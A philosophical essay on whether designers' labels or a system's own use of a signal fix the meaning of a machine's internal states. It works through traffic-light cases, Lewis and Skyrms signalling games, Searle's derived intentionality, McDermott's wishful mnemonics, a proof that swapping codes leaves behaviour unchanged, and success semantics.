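# Who Fixes What a Machine's Internal Signals Mean: Designers' Intentions and the Interpretation the System Applies

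## The red light, the road convention and the car that could read it as go

Computers, robots and neural networks work through internal states, such as numbers in memory, switch positions and patterns of activity across artificial neurons. Engineers often describe these states as though they were words. A number in a self-driving car, for example, "means" that the light ahead is red. Such descriptions are useful, but it is not obvious what makes them true. It might be the engineer's label, how the rest of the machine uses the number, the training that produced it, or the customs of the people around the machine. Perhaps the number has a meaning only for someone who reads it from outside. Philosophers call this the problem of intentionality, content or aboutness. In *Semantics in robotics*, a paper written for engineers, Freestone reports that a century and a half of concerted work has produced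 no accepted solution, and that some philosophers have concluded there is nothing to explain.

The question matters in practice because people who specify, buy or inspect an automated system rely on descriptions of its internal states. If a car accelerates whenever a state labelled "red" occurs, the label is a poor guide to what the car will do. Traffic lights are a convenient test case because people have already agreed on and written down what the colours mean, there are few possible responses, and a wrong response is immediately obvious.

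### The parts of the case

A car approaches a red light at a junction. Its camera module p (for perception) turns the scene x into an internal state p(x), and its planner π turns that state into an action π(p(x)). A bystander sees only the scene and the action. Real driving software has many more stages, with memory and feedback, and a single trained network may have no clear border between seeing and planning. This example keeps only the two parts the question needs, one that sets a state and one that acts on it.

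A *signal* is a state, inside or outside a system, that some process responds to. This case contains two signals, because the car responds to the lamp and the planner responds to the state p(x). Biologists often use the word more narrowly. Maynard Smith and Harper, as quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, require that a signal evolved because of its effect on other organisms and that it works because the receiver's response also evolved. Their definition suits biology because it excludes accidental effects. Applying it to machines would prejudge what part history plays in fixing meaning, which is one of the questions in dispute.

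A signal's *content*, or meaning, is what it is about or what its receiver is supposed to do in response. Its *producer* is the part of the system that sets it, and its *consumer* is the part that acts on it. For the state p(x), the camera module is the producer and the planner is the consumer.

Suppose now that p(x) can be 1 or 0, and that the engineers document 1 as "red light" and 0 as "green light". This is the *intended semantics*, the meaning that designers give a signal in labels, documentation or plans. The *applied interpretation* is how the system itself interprets the signal, as shown by what it does in response. If the planner brakes on 1 and drives on 0, the two agree. The documentation doesn't guarantee this agreement, because the planner responds only to the number.

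### Why red means stop among people

Article 23 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, whose parties range from Austria to Viet Nam, defines what the colours of traffic lights mean. In the English text published by Riigi Teataja, the Estonian state gazette, "A red light shall mean that traffic may not proceed". Vehicles must stay behind the stop line or, if there is none, behind the level of the signal. Green means that traffic may proceed, but drivers must not enter a junction so congested that they probably would not clear it before the lights change. Amber alone means that vehicles may not pass unless they are too close to stop safely. Amber shown with red means that the signal is about to change, but traffic still may not proceed.

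Even in this simple code, a light's meaning depends on the whole display and its setting, not on colour alone. An additional green arrow lets traffic move in its direction whatever the main lamps show, and a red lamp for pedestrians does not apply to drivers. States can also vary the code. The United Nations record of the treaty shows that Austria entered a reservation allowing its green lights to flash.

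A treaty can assign a meaning to a green light, but crossing on green is safe because the drivers on the other road stop. The American philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of such regularities in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a regularity in a population is a convention when the following conditions nearly always hold. Everyone conforms to it. Everyone believes that the others conform, and this belief gives each person a reason to conform too. People prefer general conformity to conformity by slightly fewer. Some other regularity could have served the same purpose. All of this is mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

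Stopping at red fits the idea of a convention well. A driver who expects cross traffic to move on its green has good reason to stop at her own red. She would have equally good reason to stop at green if the colours had come to have the opposite meanings. Fines give her a further reason to stop, but she could not tell from a fine alone which colour other drivers will stop for.

The delegates who drafted the treaty already had a language in which to discuss what the colours would mean. Lewis argues in *Convention* (1969) that the conventions of language itself cannot all have begun by agreement, since the first agreement would have needed some language to make it in. Programmers writing code by hand can, like the delegates, agree in words that 1 will stand for red. When training adjusts a camera module and a planner together, no such discussion takes place, so any code they come to share must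 arise in some other way.

### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis's model for this has two players. One can see the state of the world but cannot act on it. The other can act but sees only what the first player sends. Put at a junction, an attendant sees whether cross traffic is coming, and a driver sees only the attendant's lamp. Cross traffic comes half the time. The lamp shows red or green, and the driver stops or goes. Both players earn 1 if the driver stops for cross traffic or goes when the way is clear, and both earn 0 otherwise. (On a real road a needless stop costs seconds and a needless go can cost a life, but the game does without that difference.)

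The average payoff is half the payoff when traffic comes plus half the payoff when the way is clear, which gives the following values.

| | Driver stops on red, goes on green | Driver goes on red, stops on green | Driver ignores the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant shows red for traffic, green for clear | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Attendant shows green for traffic, red for clear | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Attendant always shows the same colour | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

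Two codes, the familiar one and its reverse, earn the full score of 1. A driver who reads the lamp by the opposite code from the one it follows is wrong every time, which is worse than ignoring the lamp and being right half the time by chance.

Each of the two good codes is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Planer and Godfrey-Smith make the same point in *Communication and Representation* (2020) with the lanterns of the American Revolution. A sexton hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere prepares accordingly. They add that a sender who always shows the same sign conveys nothing, because the sign does not change the probability of any state of the world. An attendant who only ever shows red and a driver who pays no attention are also in equilibrium, although both would gain from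 a code.

Exchanging red and green in both the attendant's rule and the driver's rule leaves every payoff in the table unchanged. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, a book that takes up Lewis's game, argues that this symmetry makes the meaning of the signals purely conventional in the model, since nothing about redness favours one code over the other. He allows that real signals may have some natural salience, and perhaps traffic lights do. Beck, Salem and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenon-Signal Model*, a method for describing how information flows between road users, note that sign designers exploit an association between red and danger that many people already have. Such an association can explain why people chose red, but green could still have served the same purpose.

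Skyrms also discusses the cells with payoff 0, such as the one where the attendant shows red for traffic and the driver goes on red. The lamp here carries as much information as it can, but the driver always does the wrong thing. Anyone who knows the attendant's rule can tell from the colour whether traffic is coming, and anyone who knows the driver's rule can tell what the driver will do. The amount of information a signal carries therefore does not determine whether communication has succeeded. Skyrms thinks that where sender and receiver want the same outcome, we can define success without adding what the sender intended or what the receiver took the signal to mean. Information about the state has then been passed on perfectly if the receiver acts just as he would have if he had seen the state himself.

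### Codes that nobody intended

Lewis assumed that players choose rationally and share knowledge of the game. Skyrms dropped both assumptions and, as Godfrey-Smith (2013) recounts, replaced choice with natural selection, then extended the model to learning by trial and error and by imitating successful individuals.

The evolutionary version imagines a large population of attendants and another of drivers. A strategy that earns more than the average in its population spreads, and one that earns less shrinks. If q is the share of a population that follows some strategy, U the average payoff to that strategy and Ū the average payoff in the population, then

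dq/dt = q (U − Ū).

Let s be the share of attendants who show red for traffic, the rest doing the reverse, and r the share of drivers who stop on red, the rest again doing the reverse. An attendant with the familiar rule earns r on average, and one with the mirror rule earns 1 − r. Putting these into the equation, and doing the same for the drivers, gives

ds/dt = s (1 − s)(2r − 1) and dr/dt = r (1 − r)(2s − 1).

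If more than half the drivers stop on red, attendants who show red for traffic become more common, and the more common they become, the more a driver gains by stopping on red. If fewer than half do, these attendants become less common and drivers gain less by stopping on red. The system has five resting points: the four combinations in which each population is uniform, and the one in which both are evenly split. Only the two working codes are stable. Almost every starting mixture leads to one of them, and the proportions in that mixture determine which.

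Individual learning gives a similar result with an even simpler mechanism. Skyrms describes a sender with one urn for each state and a receiver with one urn for each signal. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the state she sees, and its colour determines which signal she sends. The receiver draws from the urn for that signal to choose his act. If the act succeeds, each puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour, which makes the same choice a little more likely next time. Neither has a plan or knows that the other exists. For two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, Skyrms cites a mathematical proof that this process reaches a working code with probability one.

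The result has limits. In *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, Huttegger (2007) found that selection can also lead to partial communication, although random drift may dislodge a population from it. States with no communication were always unstable in the games he analysed. In a later chapter of *Signals*, Skyrms ties his own claim that only working codes are stable to equally probable states, and he introduces unequal probabilities as bad news. At the junction, if the way is clear nine times in ten, a driver who ignores the lamp and always goes already earns 0.9, so he gains much less from a code than he would if both states were equally likely. Real junctions and real training data are seldom evenly balanced, so the result is best taken as a proof that meaning can start without intentions, not as a forecast that it will.

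### Whether a car takes part in the convention

On Lewis's account, a car that stops at red conforms to the convention without being a party to it, at least on any ordinary view of such cars. A party believes that others conform and conforms partly for that reason. The two-part car has a state for the lamp and a rule for the brakes, but no beliefs about what other drivers expect or what they believe others know. The parties are the engineers who built it to stop because drivers stop, its owner, and the drivers who count on it. In much the same way, a level-crossing gate conforms to the railway's rules without being a party to them.

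Two possibilities complicate this answer. Lewis's conditions need to hold only nearly always, so the convention can survive a few machines among millions of human drivers. But if machines drove most vehicles, cars could keep stopping at red while the beliefs that made this a convention became rare. We would then have to say either that red no longer meant stop by convention, or that the convention now held among the makers and passengers of cars. A future car might also have a planner that models what other drivers expect and acts on the model. Lewis's definition does not settle whether such a model is a belief in his sense.

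Skyrms's account requires less of a participant, only a rule that the consequences of its use can reshape. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) group evolution, learning and choice together because in all three the results of behaviour feed back on the rules of sender and receiver. A planner trained with penalties for running red lights meets this requirement as a receiver. A fixed program can meet it indirectly, if the manufacturer withdraws versions that run red lights and keeps those that stop. But the feedback does not reach the sender, because the city does not change its lamps to suit the car's habits. The car is therefore more like a newcomer who has to learn an existing code than like one of Skyrms's founding players.

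Skyrms's signaling games fit the modules inside the car more closely. The camera module receives images of the scene, but only the planner can brake, and its only information about the scene is the number it gets from the camera module. If training adjusts both modules by how well the car drives, then p is the sender, π is the receiver, and the state between them is the signal. Skyrms also applies his games at this scale, to signals between the cells of a single organism. But the game is symmetric between the two possible codes. The road convention requires the car to stop at red, but it doesn't determine whether 1 or 0 should signal red to the planner.

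### What the scene does not contain

Freestone argues that a car cannot work out what the lamp means by examining it, however closely. He is responding to a hope he finds in parts of the robotics literature, that a robot will one day enter a new place and learn from its sensors alone what the objects there are for and what people mean by their words. His main example is an ornamental mug. It looks like any other mug and its shape suits it for drinking, but the household does not drink from it. No measurement of the mug reveals this, because its being ornamental depends on a history of what certain people do with it.

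Freestone holds that semantics consists of conventions of human behaviour, in particular a mapping from messages to the actions people take on receiving them. He rejects as incoherent the other idea of semantics, that data contain their meaning and a good enough algorithm can extract it. Since the mapping is not part of the message, a receiver must learn it or get it from somebody. Humans are in the same position. Freestone suggests that they seem to read meaning directly off a scene only because perception fills the scene in from past experience.

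A camera can measure the wavelength and brightness of the red light and its position at the top of the column, but none of these measurements contains the instruction to stop. All of them could be the same under the mirror code.

The argument is narrower than the paper's subtitle, *environmental data can't yield conventions of human behaviour*, suggests. Freestone says that data free of humans cannot yield semantics, but he grants that a system could learn a convention by observing people over several trials. Recordings of traffic are full of people, so a car trained on many hours of ordinary driving has plenty of evidence that vehicles stop at red, and can learn to stop too. It learns the regularity in the recordings, and would have learned the mirror code just as efficiently from recordings made in a place that used it.

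Freestone's usage also leaves no term for a machine's interpretation of a signal when its response differs from the human one. He quotes with approval a remark by the physicist Ed Fredkin, "The meaning of information is given by the process that interprets it". By that standard, if a planner accelerates whenever the camera reports red, the report means go. Yet Freestone follows roboticists in reserving the word "semantics" for effects on humans, which excludes the planner's own mapping from data to actions. Both usages are reasonable. But the mapping still needs a name, because it determines whether anyone gets hurt when a car departs from the road's code. "Applied interpretation" names it without settling whether it is a meaning in the full sense.

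### Five cars at a red light

In an ordinary car, the camera module sets a state to 1 for a red light and 0 for a green one, and the planner stops the car if the state is 1 and lets it go if the state is 0. Five variations on this case separate the things that might fix what the state means.

**Car A** has a faulty camera module that records red as green, so it sets 0 for both colours. The planner works as designed. It drives on when it receives 0, and takes the car through the red light.

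**Car B** has a working camera module that outputs 1 when the light is red. But because of an error in the code or training, its planner treats 1 as go and 0 as stop.

**Car C** has the codes swapped in both modules. The camera module sets 0 for red and 1 for green, and the planner stops on 0 and goes on 1. The car still stops at red, although both modules are wrong according to the documentation.

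**Car D** is an ordinary car except that its planner has a second input, an emergency flag, which overrides the lamp. The flag is up because an ambulance behind the car needs the lane, so the car edges across on red. It would have stopped if the flag had been down.

**Car E** comes from an invented country where red lamps mean go and green lamps mean stop. Its makers trained it there, and it drove without fault. Then somebody shipped it here without changing it.

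| Car | State at a red lamp | State at a green lamp | Planner's rule | At red | At green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 stop, 0 go | stops | goes |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 stop, 0 go | goes | goes |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 go, 0 stop | goes | stops |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 stop, 1 go | stops | goes |
| D, flag up | 1 | 0 | 1 stop, 0 go, unless the flag is up | goes | goes |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 go, 0 stop | goes | stops |

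At a red light, a bystander sees A, B, D and E do the same thing. At a green light, A drives on and B halts. In Lewis's terms, A behaves like the driver who ignores the lamp and gets a payoff of 1/2, while B gets 0. In Car A, the information about the lamp is lost before the planner acts, and inspecting the state can't recover it. Car B is an example, within one machine, of Skyrms's case of full information and constant failure, because its state tracks the lamp perfectly but its planner always responds in the wrong way.

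Cars B and E have the same entries in every column of the table. No test at the lights will tell them apart, and neither will a complete printout of their present states and rules. They differ only in their history. The planner in B went wrong, while the planner in E does what training shaped it to do, but in a place where that behavior is no longer suitable. Some theories of meaning treat this difference as decisive, and others treat it as irrelevant.

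Car C raises the opposite puzzle, since it behaves faultlessly and only its documentation is wrong. A short proof shows that making the same swap in both the producer and the consumer of a signal always leaves behaviour unchanged. Finally, Car D shows why we shouldn't infer what a state means from a single action. The car went, but its behaviour at other red lights shows that its state still counted as a reason to stop.

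### A real car that slows down for green

Cars on sale also depart from the road's code, sometimes by design. One version of the Tesla Model S owner's manual describes a beta driver-assistance feature that responds to traffic lights and stop signs while cruise control or automatic steering is on. According to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, the car slows for every traffic light it detects, including green lights, blinking yellow lights and lights that are switched off. A red line on the dashboard display marks where the car will stop. The driver must briefly press the accelerator to cross, which turns the line grey; otherwise the car stops, even if the light is green.

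One exception shows that the software does distinguish the colours. When the car ahead continues through a green light, the Tesla follows without confirmation, provided that it is not in a turning lane and detects the driver's hands on the wheel. It is not designed to proceed at a red light. Green therefore has its own role inside the car, roughly "stop unless the driver or the car in front shows otherwise", which is not what green means to other drivers.

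None of the five cars quite matches this one. The camera module works and the planner does what its designers wanted, so the intended semantics and the applied interpretation agree, but both differ from road convention. Under Article 23 of the treaty, a plain green light permits drivers to proceed but does not order them to. The article requires them to move on only when they are in a lane governed by a green arrow and stopping would obstruct the vehicles behind them. The car does upset the expectations of the driver behind it, and Tesla warns that stopping at a green light may confuse other drivers and cause a collision, injury or death.

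## Do the designers' labels and intentions fix the meaning?

The designers' descriptions of the Tesla's states match how its software uses them, but in Cars B and C the documentation and the car's use of its states differ. One long-standing answer is that the engineers are right whatever the modules do, because a number in a machine has only the meaning people give it.

### Borrowed meaning

Dennett and Haugeland observe in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs and a book or a film can be about Paris, but an iceberg is not about anything. The book seems to need help from writers and readers that the belief does not. The American philosopher John Searle distinguished *original* from *derived* intentionality. According to 1000-Word Philosophy (2014), an online introduction, original intentionality comes from the natural activities of a mind. On this view, computers, words and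 symbols have only derived intentionality, because people program the computers and give the words and symbols their meaning.

A thing's content is derived if it has that content only because someone gives it. A printed railway timetable is about trains because people drew it up and read it that way. If somebody types it into a computer that answers questions about departures, the answers are about trains for the same reason. Haugeland held that computer symbols in general mean only what we say they mean.

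In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program, however clever, is never enough by itself to produce intentionality, since a person could carry out the same program and still lack the intentionality in question. According to *Searle*, lecture notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, a chess computer that "wants" to take a bishop has at most a derivative intentionality, which depends on that of its programmers.

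The view is most convincing for a car whose software people wrote by hand. Nothing about the number 1 connects it with red lights, and elsewhere in the same car a 1 may record that a door is open. The obvious difference is that the engineers gave the two 1s different uses. Their decision also gives the state a meaning before the car reaches its first traffic light, and it explains how a state can be wrong. Car A's camera module sets 0 in front of a red lamp, which is an error because the engineers meant 0 to stand for green. If we look only at when the 0 occurs, we find it for both colours and have no reason to call either occasion a mistake.

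Even if all of a machine's content comes from people, it need not come from the designers. Someone who buys a kitchen timer and uses it for chess can make its ring mean that a player has run out of time, though the manufacturer intended it only for cooking. Designers may therefore have to share their authority over what a machine's signals mean with its users, or lose it to them.

### The perverse programmer

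In *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on whether people and AI systems can share concepts, Cappelen and Dever (2024) give the designers' side to a character called Alfred, a sceptic who sees no need for a philosophical theory of what AI systems mean. He suggests that when a program produces an output, the programmer is really the one speaking. The reply to him in the dialogue uses the example of a programmer with perverse intentions.

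1. If a program's output is the programmer speaking, the output means whatever the programmer means by it.
2. A programmer could mean something by it that has nothing to do with what the network detects.
3. Suppose that a network is good at detecting moles on skin, and that its programmer privately means its outputs as verdicts on murder. By step 1, the network is now a legal program, and a very bad one.
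4. But the network responds to the same photographs in the same way as before. It is still a good mole detector, and a private plan cannot turn it into a bad legal program.
5. So the output is not simply the programmer speaking.

Cappelen and Dever make the same point with a stop-sign detector, which a programmer could turn into a bad giraffe detector just by meaning "giraffe". The result is just as odd if an engineer at the manufacturer decides that 1 in the ordinary car stands for "giraffe ahead". The camera module would then be wrong at practically every red light, and the planner would be braking for giraffes that aren't there, even though the car would still get its passengers home safely.

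Alfred answers that the network is a mole detector because people trained it on moles, and he concedes that a programmer's strange private plans make no difference. This answer is sensible, but it gives up the claim he was defending. The training would have been the same whatever the programmer was secretly thinking, and someone who had never met the programmer could learn about it from the records. Cappelen and Dever build their own theory from external facts of this kind. They do not claim to have refuted Alfred, who can still argue that a program no more needs content than a calculator or a hammer does.

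Someone who wanted to keep the programmer's authority could do better than Alfred by attacking step 2. Ordinary speakers cannot mean just anything by their words either. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, a paper about the vocabulary of AI research, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) note that many linguists and philosophers follow Paul Grice in tying linguistic meaning to communicative intentions. On Grice's account, roughly, a speaker means something by intending an audience to respond in a certain way, partly because they recognise that intention. The perverse programmer has a secret plan for the outputs that nobody is supposed to recognise, and so doesn't mean anything by them.

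This defends the theory against cases of secret intentions, so we should also test it on openly stated ones. Suppose a company sincerely believes that murderers have distinctive moles. It sells the network to courts with the word "guilty" on the screen and explains in the manual what the word is for. I think most people would agree with the designers that the word on the screen means guilty. They would also say that the accusations are often false, and that the company could not excuse itself by saying that the program had only ever detected moles.

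The company, however, has settled only the meaning of an English word that judges will read. The activity inside the network still correlates with moles. The Gricean defence works only where an audience can recognise an intention, and the planner in our simple car cannot. It receives a 1 or a 0 and has no access to how the engineers hoped it would interpret them. So designers may well have authority over what dashboard messages mean without having the same authority over what the state p(x) means.

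### Names that run ahead of the program

Drew McDermott, an American computer scientist, made a more practical complaint about labels in 1976. AI researchers were giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question unless he can show otherwise, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a short review of McDermott's paper that shares its title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes the fault as naming things after what you would like the program to do, and adds that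 McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

McDermott's targets included semantic networks, diagrams whose labelled nodes stand for concepts and whose labelled links stand for relations between them. A network might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, an essay on this part of the paper, quotes McDermott's suggestion to rename the second node G1073, so that the program records only that happiness is a G1073. The essay then replaces every name. The English names "don't grow back" once they are gone, so nobody could tell whether G1071(G1072, G1073) was supposed to be about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

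The ordinary car does better on this test. If we rename its state G0034 and lose the manual, an engineer can put red and green lamps in front of the camera and watch the number change, then set the number by hand and watch the brakes. She will soon write "red light, so stop" beside the 1. The essay itself points to the reason. We can recognise a beaver under any name because what we know about beavers is connected with what we see and do, whereas the HAPPINESS node is connected only to other nodes.

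Renaming also helps us understand the cars that go wrong. In Car B, the engineer would find that 1 goes with a red lamp on the camera's side but with driving on the planner's side, so no single word from the old manual would fit both. In Car C, she would find a working code and write a new manual with the numbers swapped.

As McDermott argues, a hopeful name is no evidence that a program has the ability it names. The name could still record what a part is supposed to do. An engineer who calls a variable `red_light` tells her colleagues what to check, and she begs the question only if she skips the check.

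The habit he complained about has spread well beyond variable names. Mitchell finds it in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, which are often named after the skill people hope they measure. One of her examples is the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Machines had passed the measured human score on it, and headlines announced that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans in natural-language understanding. But the test covered a very limited version of that skill, and Mitchell points out that a machine can score well on many such tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts. She argues that even if scientists use these words only as shorthand, the words mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

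LaCroix and colleagues describe a newer difficulty they call "glosslighting". A researcher gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, benefits from the word's everyday associations, and can retreat to the definition if challenged. They give "reasoning" as an example. The paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, was titled "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", but it left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues do not think glosslighting requires a conscious intention to deceive, since its effects on readers are foreseeable either way.

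Their examples are a problem for the view that labels fix meaning, because when a label has two senses, we still have to ask which one the machine's state is supposed to have. If we answer "the technical one", we have to examine the machine to find out what the technical definition picks out in it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that still relies on McDermott's warning, recommends plainer descriptions. We might say that a system's output contains the answer, rather than that the system knows it. For the car, we would write "1 when the lamp is red" and, as a separate entry, "brakes on 1", which would make Car B's fault visible on the page.

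### Swapping the codes

Car C drives faultlessly with the documented codes reversed. We can prove that such a swap is always possible and never affects behaviour, however many codes a machine uses.

As before, the car's response to a scene x is π(p(x)). Let S be the finite set of internal codes, and let σ (sigma) be any relabelling of S, meaning a rule that replaces each code with a code in S and never gives two different codes the same replacement. Because S is finite, such a rule always has an inverse, σ⁻¹, that restores the original codes.

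Now build a new car. Its camera module applies σ to whatever the old one would have set, and its planner undoes σ before responding as the old one would have done:

p′(x) = σ(p(x)) and π′(s) = π(σ⁻¹(s)).

For every scene x,

π′(p′(x)) = π(σ⁻¹(σ(p(x)))) = π(p(x)).

The new car therefore does exactly what the old one did in every scene. In Car C, σ swaps 0 and 1, so applying it twice restores the original value.

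| Step | Red lamp | Green lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the ordinary car, p(x) | 1 | 0 |
| Code in Car C, σ(p(x)) | 0 | 1 |
| Code after undoing the swap | 1 | 0 |
| Action in both cars | stop | go |

Lewis's signalling game has the same symmetry, but here it occurs inside a single machine. Three codes can be relabelled in six ways, counting the one that changes nothing. An eight-bit state has 256 codes, and the number of ways to relabel them has 507 digits. The engineers chose one of these labellings for their documentation, and no road test will reveal which.

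The planner and anything else that reads the state must undo the swap. If Car C's dashboard still follows the original manual, it will show a green light whenever the car stops at a red one. An engineer who uses that manual to read the car's logs will make the same mistake. The manual is like a decoder for a human consumer, and nobody updated it after the swap. If the manual fixed the meaning, we would have to say that Car C's camera module always reports the wrong colour and its planner always misreads the report. A defender of the designers can accept this, since two errors sometimes cancel out. But this description doesn't help us predict what the car will do, and it would lead us to "correct" the camera module, which would send the car through red lights.

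Relabelling has a limit, which matters more for safety than the freedom does. It changes the names of the states and leaves the pairing of lamp with action alone. Car B pairs red with go, and the ordinary car pairs red with stop. Since no relabelling can change an action, Car B is not a relabelled ordinary car under any choice of σ. It results from making the swap in the planner and leaving the camera module as it was:

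π(σ(p(red))) = π(σ(1)) = π(0) = go.

With two lamps, two codes and two actions, there are four possible camera modules and four possible planners, which makes sixteen possible cars. Only the ordinary car and Car C stop at red and go at green. Car B and its relabelled twin do the reverse. The remaining twelve do the same thing at both colours, because either the camera module gives both colours the same code or the planner responds to both codes in the same way. Car A is one of these. Its camera module gives 0 for both colours, and swapping the codes would only change that to 1 for both.

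So the view that a code's meaning is arbitrary is right about the choice between the ordinary car and Car C. Extending it to Car B would be a bad mistake, because Car B runs a red light however we describe its internal states.

### What designers can settle

The best argument for designers' intentions is that they help explain how a device can be faulty. Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes, two Dutch philosophers of technology, tie an artefact's function to a *use plan*, a series of actions for reaching a goal with the artefact's help. Designers devise these plans and pass them on to users. On this account, people who ascribe a function to an artefact also need good grounds for believing that it can do its part in the plan. A new kind of device can therefore have a function, and fail to perform it, before anyone has used it successfully. The requirement of good grounds also answers the case of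 the perverse programmer, since nobody has grounds for expecting a mole detector to identify murderers.

Beth Preston, another philosopher of artefacts, thinks this gives designers too much say. She holds that an artefact's proper function comes from the history of its kind, in particular from what earlier examples did that led people to keep reproducing them. Bubble wrap seems to support her view. Its inventors were trying to make textured wallpaper, but manufacturers have kept producing it because it protects parcels. Vermaas and Houkes can reply that later manufacturers and users had plans of their own, and that a theory based on reproduction has trouble with the first item of a new kind. A prototype car that drives through a red light on its first outing seems to have malfunctioned, even though there are no earlier successful examples of its kind.

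Both sides can agree that a part may have a job it fails to do, and the designers of Car B need this idea to say that the planner is at fault. The road convention shows that the car as a whole is doing something wrong, but not which module is responsible. If a mechanic reverses the planner's rule, she gets the ordinary car. If she reverses the camera module's codes instead, she gets Car C, which drives equally well. The engineers' plan settles which repair is correct. They intended 1 to stand for red, and the camera module followed this but the planner did not. Other teams may also have built dashboards and logging tools that rely on this decision, which is a practical reason to respect it. In Car A, the plan isn't needed to locate the fault, because no change to the planner could make up for a camera module that sets the same code for both colours.

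The designers' intentions can therefore determine what counts as a malfunction in Car B, but not what its planner does with a 1. A defender of derived content might say that a machine's state has only the meaning its designers intended, and that the planner's response is mere mechanism. On that view, a buyer could know what the state means without knowing whether the car will stop.

Designers also decide less about what a system's internal signals mean when they train it than when they write it by hand. An engineer who trains a camera module and a planner together may intend only that the car should stop at red lights. She may not have chosen a code for red, or even know which of the thousands of numbers passing between the modules represent it. She can still call it a malfunction if the car runs a red light. But if no one planned what those numbers should stand for, her intentions give no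 reason to locate the fault in one module rather than the other, and she could fix the problem by changing either one.

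## Meaning as the use a system makes of a signal

When training produces a code that nobody planned, the engineer has no label to consult, but she can still watch what the planner does with each number. Some philosophers and engineers would look first at how the planner uses the number even if a label existed. Fredkin summarized their view in the remark that information gets its meaning from the process that interprets it. Freestone traces the remark to a post Fredkin made on Twitter on 11 June 2009, when the site's 140-character limit left little room to explain what counts as interpreting.

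In 1948, the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory, which gave engineers a reason to look beyond the message itself. Shannon measured the statistical properties of messages and set aside their meaning as irrelevant to reproducing them at the far end of a line. Freestone adds a practical reason for leaving out the sender's intention: an engineer can measure a message's effect on its receiver, but she can't measure an intention as an output.

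### Meaning M to a receiver

In *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness*, Ukachoke (2026) defines meaning in a way that we can apply to a machine. Information means M to a receiver if it causes the receiver to incorporate M into its later activities. For example, if someone sees the written Chinese word 意识 and then says or writes "consciousness", that is what the word means to them. In another context they may take it to mean "awareness", and it means nothing to someone who disregards it. Ukachoke infers that no pattern has a fixed meaning, and that in principle any pattern could mean anything to some receiver in the right circumstances.

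In the ordinary car, a 1 from the camera module causes the planner to brake, so it means "stop" to the planner. If the same 1 causes the dashboard software to draw a red lamp, it means "red lamp" to the dashboard. It means nothing to the heating software. The definition therefore allows one state to have several meanings at once, which is helpful when parts of a machine follow different manuals, as in a Car C whose dashboard nobody updated.

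The definition is clearest when M is a word that the receiver repeats, and harder to apply when M is a state of affairs. A planner that brakes has brought stopping into its activity, but it is unclear whether it has also brought in the red lamp or the lorry approaching from the left. To settle this, we need a way to work out what a consumer's signals are about from what the consumer does.

### What has to be true for the action to work

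The American philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed a theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and in the article *Biosemantics* (1989). She asks what the world has to be like for the response of the consumer, the part of the system that uses the signal, to do its job. One of her examples is a bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull the bacterium towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it.

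If we look only at how the signal arises, we will say that it indicates magnetic north. Millikan looks at the consumer, which here is whatever moves the bacterium in the direction of the pull. This movement does the bacterium good only if there is water without oxygen in that direction, so that is what the signal is about. Suppose someone holds a bar magnet over the dish and the bacterium swims up and dies. The magnets inside it responded to the local field just as they always do, but the signal was false by the standard of what the consumer needed. (For Millikan, what a part is supposed to do depends on natural selection or a similar history, and much of her account of error rests on this.)

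Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had suggested something similar in *Facts and Propositions* (1927). His example was a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. Ramsey was willing to say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and that its belief is true if avoiding them is useful. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in a 1990 article, *Success Semantics*, which gave the theory its usual name. In his version, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will achieve what the agent wants.

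For a simple consumer such as the planner π, we can write this as

content of s = the situations in which the action π(s) succeeds.

In the game with the attendant and the driver, stopping succeeds if cross traffic is coming, and going succeeds if the way is clear. If we score the ordinary car the same way, its state 1 means that cross traffic is coming and its state 0 means that the way is clear. The engineers' manual labels these states "red light" and "green light". The camera module responds to the lamp, but the lamp matters to the passengers only because of what other drivers do when they see their own lights. The lamp plays the same part as the magnetic field does for the bacterium.

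The formula needs some care because an action can fail for reasons unrelated to the signal. Stopping also requires working brakes and a road that isn't covered in ice. If we included every such requirement in the content, a 1 would mean that cross traffic is coming, the brakes work, the road is dry, and so on without end. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, raised a related objection to Whyte in 1994, arguing that an agent with only true beliefs can still fail because of something about which it has no belief. For the car, we can reduce the difficulty by comparing the two states. Working brakes are useful whichever code the planner receives, whereas cross traffic determines whether stopping or going is right. We can therefore treat the brakes as background and the traffic as content. This works for a planner with two codes, but in a larger system it may be much less obvious what counts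 as background.

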